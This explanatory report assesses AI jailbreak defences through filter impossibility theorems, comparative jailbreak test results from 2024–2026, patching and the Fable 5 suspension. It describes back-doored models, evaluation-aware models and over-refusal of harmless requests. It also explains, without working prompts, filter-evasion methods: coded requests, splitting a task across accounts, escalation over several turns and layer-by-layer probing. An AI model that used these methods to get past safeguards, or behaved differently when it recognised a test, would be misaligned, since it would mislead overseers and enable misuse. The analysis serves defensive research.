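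The theorem is that for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of malicious prompts such that no prompt filter much faster than the model can tell the malicious prompts from the innocent ones. It needs several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and has no full access to the model's workings when it is in use.
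- The filter has to let innocent prompts through, and there are enough different innocent prompts to hide a message among them.

The phrase "there exist a model" limits what the theorem proves. Ball and colleagues design their model to look for a puzzle in every prompt, solve it and obey the message inside, and they acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived. The theorem doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT could be made to behave this way.

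Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology, which goes further than the theorem. Ball and colleagues do have an answer to the charge of artificiality, which is that weaknesses cryptographers first found in contrived examples have later led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016.

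A simpler version of the gap has already appeared in practice. Quanta Magazine reports that Jaiden Fairoze and his collaborators got harmful requests past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok without advanced cryptography, using a simple code that the models could decode but the filters could not. Some filters at the time were therefore too weak for the models behind them, though a developer can improve a filter to catch any particular code.

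### Stronger filters and output filters

The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, because such a filter could decode any hidden request that the model could. Anthropic's prototype came close to this, since it used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ball and colleagues object that a developer with a trustworthy filter of that size could use it in place of the model, and that if the filter isn't trustworthy, someone has to make it so. This objection is about expense and trust, and doesn't prove that the arrangement fails. A filter trained for one narrow task may also be easier to trust than a model that has to help with everything.

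Two other theorems cover filters more powerful than the model, but they require the model to help the attacker. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, anyone can encrypt a message with the model's public key, but only the model has the private key to decrypt it. Both theorems describe a model with a hidden back door, which might worry a developer that bought a model from a company it didn't trust. Jailbreaks of a model whose developer wants it to refuse don't work this way.

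Output filters also have limits. Ball and colleagues prove that for any model, one can construct another model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the new model's harmful outputs from the old model's ordinary ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In the proof, an output is harmful because of a puzzle hidden in it, which no efficient filter can run long enough to solve. The definition of harm is simply assumed to solve the puzzle, as a stand-in for the consequences the output would have in the world.

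A filter may not be able to tell that a business plan is harmful if its bad effects appear only when someone carries it out, an example similar to one Ball and colleagues give. A weapon recipe is different, because the jailbreak fails unless the user can extract the recipe from the answer. Ball and colleagues also point out that output filters are easy to build wherever it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful.

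The probe in Anthropic's newer system falls outside the main theorem for a different reason. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters outside the model's workings, whereas the probe reads the model's internal activity. When the model decodes a hidden request, the result may show up there. In the mailroom, this would be like watching the recipient's face while they read the letter. The probe isn't guaranteed to interpret the model's activity correctly, but it doesn't have to decode the request itself.

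Other researchers have claimed more broadly that a weaker model can't reliably detect when someone has jailbroken a stronger one. That may well be true if "reliably" means every time, but the claim is less useful than it sounds because recognising a recipe takes less ability than writing one. Sharma and colleagues found that larger filters were consistently more robust. Still, filters built on Anthropic's small Haiku models caught most attacks on larger Claude models.

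### Can a filter judge what a text means?

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) question whether any filter, however powerful, can judge meaning. Their first argument is about computer programs and uses Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

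For instance, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upward and delete your files if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians believe there is no such number, but nobody has proved it. A perfect malware detector would have to settle that question to determine whether the program ever deletes anything.

A filter can block this program, and few honest users would miss it. Rice's theorem rules out a detector that is right about every program, but not one that blocks all harmful programs along with some harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They compare the practical problem to detecting viruses, which software makers have never done perfectly but still do well enough to catch a great many. The theorem also has little bearing on a recipe written for a human reader.

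Their second argument also covers short texts. If a user and a model share a code, an innocent sentence can stand for a prohibited one. For any allowed text and any prohibited text, there is some code that turns one into the other. A filter that reads only the output and has no information about which codes the user knows would have to block everything or nothing.

The proof's logic is sound, but it requires the filter to block any text that could possibly be a coded recipe, which is an unusually strict demand. It also leaves out a practical problem for the attacker. Someone who wants a line of poetry to stand for a whole recipe needs a codebook that already contains the recipe. A code that works for answers the attacker hasn't seen, such as encryption, usually produces gibberish, which a filter can block.

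The user must also tell the model which code to use, normally in the prompt. Anthropic trained its first input filter to block attempts to set up coded communication, and its exchange filter reads the instructions and the coded answer together. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their impossibility result wouldn't strictly apply to a system that considers inputs and outputs together. The result therefore fits the 2025 output filter alone better than the 2026 exchange filter.

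### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

The third argument from Glukhov and colleagues is more serious for deployed products. An attacker can split a harmful task into questions that are each harmless on their own, ask them in separate conversations and combine the answers. A filter could judge every answer correctly by its rules and still fail to prevent the harm. In their examples, the attacker assembles malware from functions that each also have an ordinary use.

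Even a system that could give only two different answers might leak a prohibited text, one binary digit per query. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight digits each, would take 24,000 queries. That would be slow and easy to notice, and it would work only if the input filter let the odd instructions through. Realistic attacks split a request into far fewer questions, and each answer looks like normal work.

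An attacker who splits up a request has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model that will output letters of the alphabet is no help to someone who doesn't know how to arrange them. The method therefore suits experts better than the amateurs whom Anthropic's filters are mainly meant to stop. But an attacker can get help with the planning. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) cites earlier work in which a weaker model split up the task and passed harmless-looking parts to a stronger, safety-trained one.

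A developer could try to limit the total amount of prohibited information that leaks across all answers. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) defines such a limit and a way to guarantee it by randomising the responses. This makes the system less useful to honest users, who receive the randomised responses too.

Monitoring across conversations provides some of the information that a filter lacks when it judges each exchange alone. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who used a model to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as any applicant might. The model's provider had to compare many conversations to spot the scheme.

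A rough calculation shows how much it can help to check an account's questions together. Suppose a harmful task splits into five questions, and 1% of a service's million users ask each one in a given month for ordinary reasons. If the questions were unrelated, an honest user would ask all five with probability 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, so an account that did would stand out. In practice the questions would concern one subject, so perhaps 100 honest specialists would also ask all five. With one attacker, the developer would have 101 accounts to investigate, which a small team could manage.

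If the attacker opens five accounts and asks one question from each, every account looks like 10,000 others. A monitor can still group similar conversations from different accounts, but it has to work out whether a group is one attacker or several strangers with the same interest. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* compares these two cases by keeping the visible conversations the same and changing only whether the people behind them pool their answers. A monitor that has only the conversations must treat both cases alike. According to the paper, monitors did well in earlier studies when they could read the whole history the attacker drew on.

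To link the accounts, the developer needs information from outside the text, such as a verified identity or a payment card. Glukhov and colleagues also conclude that filtering is a security problem, which developers should manage with access controls and user monitoring as well as better classifiers. Identity and payment checks make it harder to open five accounts, but they don't stop five people from working together, or one person from taking some of the questions to another company's model. Linking accounts this way also requires the developer to keep and compare the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong.

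## Are newer systems harder to jailbreak?

If defenders are gaining on attackers, experts should need longer to jailbreak each new generation of models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this directly by measuring how much work an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the later system took about 40 times as much effort.

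Once the expert had found them, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. By the end of 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, though finding one had become much more work, at least for biology.

One pair of systems is weak evidence of a trend. AISI doesn't name them, and biological misuse is among the subjects that developers guard most heavily. AISI reports that the effort needed to jailbreak a model rose only for certain models and certain kinds of request, and that safeguards vary hugely with the developer, the subject and whether the weights are public. It also measured how often the models complied, but a compliant answer may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

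### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI's results from 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks. That spring, it took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check how effective the final safeguards were because the version it received had a configuration problem.

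Jailbreaking GPT-5.5 also gave access to more capability than jailbreaking older models did. In two of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

OpenAI prepared its next release, GPT-5.6, much more thoroughly. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on a single Nvidia A100 chip.

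OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks on which the model may make hundreds of tool calls. With the safeguards off, Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the attack text hardly impaired the model's skill. When OpenAI switched the safeguards on, the attacker's success rate fell to 10.0%, and then to 0% after further fixes. The 0% figure applies only to this attack, which OpenAI had already studied.

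People did better than the automated search. OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the filters' results in real time. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak before the launch in July, but AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

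AISI's jailbreaks lasted through long tasks, which also weakens one of OpenAI's arguments. OpenAI worries less about narrow jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of turns, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each turn would soon find it too much work. That is reasonable, but AISI's testers didn't have to keep finding new jailbreaks.

Four private testing companies also attacked the system for over a month with similar inside information, and OpenAI says that before launch it fixed everything they found. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take "considerable time and effort". AISI's results show that the system fell short of that aim against experts with inside information, but they don't show how long an outsider would need.

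### The model alone and the system around it

OpenAI also attacked GPT-5.6 Sol without the surrounding filters, using conversations in which the attacker adapted and escalated. Sol resisted about as well as GPT-5.5 had. The score is strict because it reflects the worst case across many attack strategies. If a model resists each of 20 strategies 95% of the time, and the results are independent, it resists all 20 only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time. A single mistake by the automatic grader can also turn a pass into a failure. OpenAI calls the results directional rather than definitive.

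Its figures for refusals in biology show no steady improvement across generations either:

| Result on OpenAI's biology tests | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to the most severe requests | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Safe responses to dual-use requests | 92.1% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 84.8% | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

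GPT-5.4 was the safest of the four but refused about 30% of the harmless requests. Sol refused about 1% of them and was slightly less safe. A developer that trusts its filters can accept this tradeoff, since the filters may catch what the model fails to refuse.

GPT-5.6's improvement therefore came mostly from the protections around the model. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. Some of the blocked activity is presumably legitimate, because OpenAI admits the safeguards inconvenience harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. On deliberately difficult tests, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of dangerous biology cases but only 80.6% of dangerous cyber cases, perhaps because so much security work can be used for both attack and defense.

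Resistance to known prompt injections has improved more clearly. OpenAI's scores below measure resistance to attacks hidden in tool results, and a score of 1 means the model resisted all of them. Connectors are links to outside services.

| Attack set | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Search and function calling | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | not given | 0.910 |

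In the second set, which uses stronger attacks, the failure rate fell from 57.7% to 9.0%. But a developer can train against attacks it already knows, and Nasr and colleagues showed that a good score on a fixed set can be badly misleading. In August 2026 OpenAI added a test with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to discover new attacks by playing against defending models. OpenAI can learn little about what to fix next from a perfect score on connectors, but an attacker that keeps learning can keep finding weaknesses.

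### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Developers are hard to compare because different organisations rarely test with the same attacks. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions (*Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail once*, 2026). It collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them. It then ran 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations against each model, with requests about weapons and cyberattacks. To count as universal, a jailbreak again had to work on more than three quarters of a domain's requests.

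| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

All four models were on the market at the same time, yet jailbreaking the two that withstood the attacks would have cost more than 200 times as much as jailbreaking Grok 4.5. That is a larger gap than AISI found between two systems released six months apart, though AISI measured expert hours rather than dollars. How hard a model is to jailbreak may therefore depend more on who built it than on when it was released.

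The results for Fable 5 and Sol are strong evidence about attacks of this kind. If as few as three in 1,000 random combinations had worked, a test of 1,000 would have missed all of them only about 5% of the time. The results are much weaker evidence about other attacks. Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand. Its first version deliberately leaves out more complex and expensive attacks that adapt during the attempt, and FAR.AI calls the standard "a floor, not a ceiling". A model that passes may still have serious weaknesses, while a failure shows that the developer hasn't blocked techniques anyone can look up. The test also didn't measure whether the answers would have helped a real attacker.

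### Passing the test and falling to experts

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round. Timing may explain part of the difference, because OpenAI worked on fixes for AISI's jailbreaks before it launched the model. The two tests also measure different things.

According to FAR.AI, the models that withstood attack had several independent layers of protection, all of which would have had to fail at once. If a system has three layers and each independently lets through one in 100 variations of an attack, one variation in a million gets past all three. A search of 1,500 variations would have about a 0.15% chance of finding one that does.

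Now suppose an expert can see which layer blocked each attempt. The expert can adjust the attack until it passes the first layer, then work on the second, then the third. If the changes that get past one layer don't undo progress on the others, this takes about 100 tries per layer, or 300 in total. AISI could see the filters' results as it worked, so it could attack the layers in roughly this way.

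An ordinary attacker usually sees only that a response has stopped. OpenAI may also restrict or ban an account long before the three-hundredth try. AISI therefore probably needed fewer hours than an equally skilled outsider would. Developers still have good reasons to give testers this advantage, since testers find more weaknesses in the time available and the developer can fix them before attackers find them.

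### Attackers who keep talking

Many published scores come from single messages, but real attackers tend to continue after a refusal. According to Kumari, Microsoft said that Crescendo, its technique of approaching a forbidden subject gradually, could get past filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (May 2026) reported on tests of 15 closed models, with roughly 30,000 single messages and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks.

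Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded a few per cent of the time with single messages and nearly 25% of the time in longer conversations. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from about 18% to 73%. Against Anthropic's Claude models, only a few per cent of single-message attacks succeeded, as did 11% to 16% of the longer ones. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate, 88%, with its reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning on cut that roughly in half, so the resistance of a single model version can depend heavily on a setting that many users never change.

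Longer conversations didn't always help the attacker. Amazon's three Nova models were harder to jailbreak over multiple turns than with a single message, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all the models tested, about 8%.

Cisco's and FAR.AI's tests used different model versions and methods, but both found Google's and xAI's models much easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results, but the agreement makes it more likely that the differences between developers are real. If so, the industry average could improve simply because the weakest developers copied what the strongest already do.

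### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI went back to strengthening the model itself with GPT-6 Astra, which followed GPT-5.6 in September 2026. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try were independent, an attacker would now need about twelve tries on average, up from two or three, and would still have to get past the filters.

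OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement and adds, in its safety overview of the model, that it extends to longer tasks, where AISI had done so well against GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) evaluates static and multi-turn jailbreaks separately, so the company evidently takes the difference seriously. But the comparison with Sol comes from OpenAI's own tests, and a refusal rate can't be used to calculate how many hours an outside expert would need to jailbreak the model.

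The next model was somewhat less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Mowshowitz thinks the adjustment only partly solved the problem. He also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being evaluated. A model that recognises a test might refuse more often than it would with a real attacker, so scores like these could overstate its resistance.

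An outside tester, SecureBio, found a related problem before the release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes asking several versions of the model for help evading biological screening. An early version without the biology filters rarely refused, although comparable versions of GPT-6 Astra had. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a customer would probably never have noticed that the model's own refusals had failed. The test measured whether the model refuses such requests, and doesn't show how long it would keep refusing if someone tried to persuade it.

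These late-2026 results show that jailbreak resistance can fall from one release to the next, even at a company working hard on it. They all come from OpenAI's models, so they can't establish how well Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 resist jailbreaks.

Meanwhile, newer models can do more harm once jailbroken. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models solved a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the test measures what an attacker could gain from a successful jailbreak, not how hard it would be to find one. If a jailbreak of a new model could do twice as much damage, the developer would have to make successful jailbreaks half as common to keep the expected harm the same.

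### Which results can be compared?

The main results since 2024 come from different testers, who measured effort in different ways:

| Date | System | Domain | Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | Two unnamed systems, six months apart | Biological misuse | AISI | About 40 times as much for the later one | Universal jailbreaks of both |
| February 2025 | Claude with Anthropic's first filters | Chemical weapons | 339 volunteers | About 3,700 hours in total | One universal jailbreak, one borderline |
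| February 2026 | GPT-5's input filter | Biological misuse | AISI | $210, after months of research | Universal jailbreak |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | AISI | Six hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | AISI | Often hours, with inside information | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber | OpenAI | Over 700,000 chip-hours | Best attack cut from 10% to 0% |
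| July 2026 | Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Weapons and cyber | FAR.AI | $58 and $278 | Universal jailbreaks |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Weapons and cyber | FAR.AI | Above $14,200 | None found |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber | OpenAI | Its own jailbreak tests | 91.5% refused, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra with full safeguards | Biology | SecureBio | Refusal test | Every request refused |

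We can compare AISI's two unnamed systems with each other, FAR.AI's four models with each other, and GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test. AISI tested both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in the same domain, but "often within hours" is vague, and AISI may not have had the same access both times. We can learn little from most other pairs of rows. The fortyfold increase, for example, concerned biology, so the six hours for GPT-5.5 don't show that progress stopped after 2025.

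The valid comparisons suggest that newer systems are harder to jailbreak in some areas. Experts needed far more effort to jailbreak systems for biological misuse, the success rate of cyber jailbreaks against OpenAI's models fell by nearly four fifths in one generation, and two developers' systems now withstand published techniques that still work on their competitors'. But AISI's cyber results show no sign that its experts needed much longer to jailbreak GPT-5.6 than GPT-5.5.

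Any measurement in hours also depends on who is attacking. In FAR.AI's figures for Grok 4.5, about 6% of random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of expert-guided ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, expert guidance raised the share from about 2% to 46%.

Testers also improve with practice, so a constant jailbreak time can hide an improvement in the safeguards. If AISI's staff became twice as fast between two models but needed six hours to jailbreak each one, the second would have taken them twelve hours at their earlier speed. But criminals can learn too, and they can build on published research and automated tools, so the current risk still depends on how long today's attackers need.

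The improvements are also concentrated in the areas where developers have worked hardest, mainly biological and chemical weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks. Nearly every model failed Tech Against Terrorism's broader test, which suggests that the record is much worse in other areas.

The Frontier Model Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Kumari reports that the Forum's new framework is meant to give its members a common way to measure the severity of cyber jailbreaks. If they used it for every release, more of the results in later tables could be compared.

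### Going elsewhere

A jailbreak-resistant model does limited good if the attacker can get the same help from another one. For any given task, what matters to an attacker is

cost = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

where c₁ to cₙ are the costs of jailbreaking each model that could do the task. By FAR.AI's estimates the minimum is $58 for anything that Grok 4.5 does well enough, however strong the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol are. Strong safeguards matter more for tasks that only the most capable models can do.

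Models with published weights lower the minimum further, because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals and run it without filters. Even unaltered open models can have weak safeguards. Help Net Security reports that in an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single messages. Against Mistral Large-2, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast, a closed model, did almost as badly, so keeping weights private doesn't guarantee good safeguards. A closed model's developer can still add better ones later, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

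In December 2025 the AI Security Institute, citing outside data, estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap still held, the safeguards on a closed model would keep most attackers from using a new ability for roughly that long. In cybersecurity, defenders could use that time to repair software with the new model before attackers have anything comparable. The delay is less useful against biological weapons, because people can't be made resistant to them in a few months. The estimate is for general performance, and an open model might lag further behind on a particular dangerous skill, especially if its developer had filtered the training data.

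People can also copy a closed model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The copy may lack the original's safeguards. OpenAI considers the model's hidden reasoning especially valuable for distillation and has tried to stop people from extracting it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in tests with automated attackers that adapted to the defences, the average success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. A concentrated effort can apparently block one method of copying quickly, at least against the attackers OpenAI used. But people can still train a copy on the ordinary answers customers see, and OpenAI acknowledges that training on even harmless coding answers may give another model skills that are useful for attacks.

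## Can patching keep pace with new attacks?

Developers who have given up on preventing every jailbreak fix jailbreaks as they appear, which Vassilev also recommends. Software companies have handled security flaws this way for decades. Whether this approach works for language models depends mainly on how often people find serious jailbreaks and how long each one keeps working.

### The patch cycle

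A fix normally goes through five stages:

1. Someone discovers a jailbreak. It may be a paid tester, an independent researcher or a criminal.
2. The developer learns of it, from a report or from its own monitoring.
3. The developer's staff reproduce it and work out which requests and models it affects.
4. They train a new filter on examples of the attack, or train the model itself to refuse them. A new filter is usually quicker.
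5. They retest the system. The reported attack should now fail, old attacks should still fail, and harmless requests should still get through.

Attackers then start work on the new version. A simple formula gives the exposure that remains:

average number of working jailbreaks = number found per month × months each one works

If two serious jailbreaks appear each month and each works for 15 days, an average of one works at any given time. If each works for only one day, the average is 2 × 1/30, or about 0.07. If they appear at random times, the chance that at least one works on a given day is about 63% in the first case and 6% in the second.

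Patching keeps pace if the average number of jailbreaks that work at any one time doesn't rise. If attackers began to find ten a month instead of two, developers would have to cut the time each one works from 15 days to three to keep the average at one.

A jailbreak's working life begins when an attacker first has it, which may be long before the developer hears of it. If a criminal uses one secretly for two weeks and the developer fixes it a day after finding out, it has worked for 15 days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Such attackers don't report the jailbreaks they find, so the developer has to spot those jailbreaks in its own records.

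Anthropic cites this kind of research in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* as a reason for keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, and admits that the policy causes real problems with customers. It later loosened the policy. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible customers can use the newer model with no data retention until a system that stores the data under their control is ready.

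### Getting a report to the developer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, wrote in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered outsiders any concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks concerning weapons, researchers had to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which might prevent them from warning other developers whose models had the same weakness. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

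In the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened a channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports. The company also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to collect reports of jailbreaks and publish how long each developer takes to fix them. Until someone publishes those times, outsiders can't put real numbers into the exposure formula.

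Google excludes jailbreaks from its bug-reporting programme, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If that were generally true, patching could hardly keep pace. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

### Does a fix cover the variants?

A patch that blocks only the reported wording does little, because the attacker can change the wording. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a defender could do better after seeing very few attacks. It used six jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o and two small open models, each with a filter on the user's input. The defender saw one or more successful examples of each strategy. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same trick to other harmful requests.

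The researchers tried five ways of defending the models with this material, and retraining the filter on it worked best. After training on one example of each strategy, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. For variants that the defender hadn't seen, such as attacks using a different code, it cut the rate by 93.6%. If 50 in 100 of these variants had worked before, about three would still work.

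Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks across both sets succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of imitations. Another method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, worked well on attacks of the same kind but much less well on variants.

Retraining the filter barely increased refusals of harmless requests. However, the harmless requests in the test came from the same collection as those used in retraining, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped keep refusals low. The filter might wrongly refuse more harmless requests from other sources.

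The bigger limitation is that the researchers chose the variants in advance. Nobody studied the retrained filter and designed an attack against it, the method Nasr and colleagues used to defeat many published defences. The experiment also assumed the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough where a single answer could do great harm. Rapid response suits cases where an attacker needs many exchanges, or first tries the jailbreak on something minor, because the developer then has time to notice.

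In a newer test of products, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI recombined known jailbreaks to cover variants as well as the published originals. It found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so Anthropic and OpenAI can evidently defend against many recombinations of known techniques. The test can't show how much of that resistance came from patches and how much from safeguards the companies had built beforehand.

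Skilled testers are harder to keep up with. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak that AISI reported in GPT-5.6, yet AISI found more in every round and expected further testing to find similar ones. The fixes may have blocked close variants of each attack but not the new attacks that experts devised next.

### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

A developer can also limit what an unpatched jailbreak is worth, by having the filter block requests well before they become dangerous. For Fable 5, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

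- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw
- low-risk dual-use work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find
- benign work, such as debugging and fixing known flaws

The filters are meant to block the first two. They also block much of the third as a safety margin and some of the fourth by mistake.

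Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 1, only those above 0.8 are dangerous, and the filter blocks everything above 0.3. The margin is the range between 0.3 and 0.8. An attacker who finds a disguise that lowers every score by 0.2 can get a request that would normally score 0.45 past the filter. But a dangerous request that would normally score 0.9 now scores 0.7, so the filter still blocks it. The attacker has jailbroken the filter without getting anything dangerous, and the developer, if it notices, has a chance to patch the weakness before somebody finds a better disguise.

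Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any earlier launch. When the safeguards blocked a request, the system sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests Anthropic was right to block, so it isn't a false-refusal rate.

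### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says Anthropic's model card described a jailbreak that AISI developed for single exchanges within hours and extended to longer tasks within days. Both accounts can be true if that jailbreak was narrow.

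On the Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called the administration about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details.

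The formal directive arrived early that evening. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it had cut off all users by about 10 p.m. According to CNAS, the US had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

Officials told Axios that they didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because those models fell short of the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the directive would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". Publicly, Amazon said only that governments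 often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

Anthropic replied that the supposed jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. It argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model what ordinary defenders would ask.

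Anthropic also said that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks at present. That would be a reply to a demand to prevent all jailbreaks, but the demands Axios reports were narrower. Officials wanted the models taken down, and the source complained that Anthropic hadn't fixed this jailbreak or paused access. Even if a developer can't prevent every jailbreak, it can still be too slow to fix a particular one.

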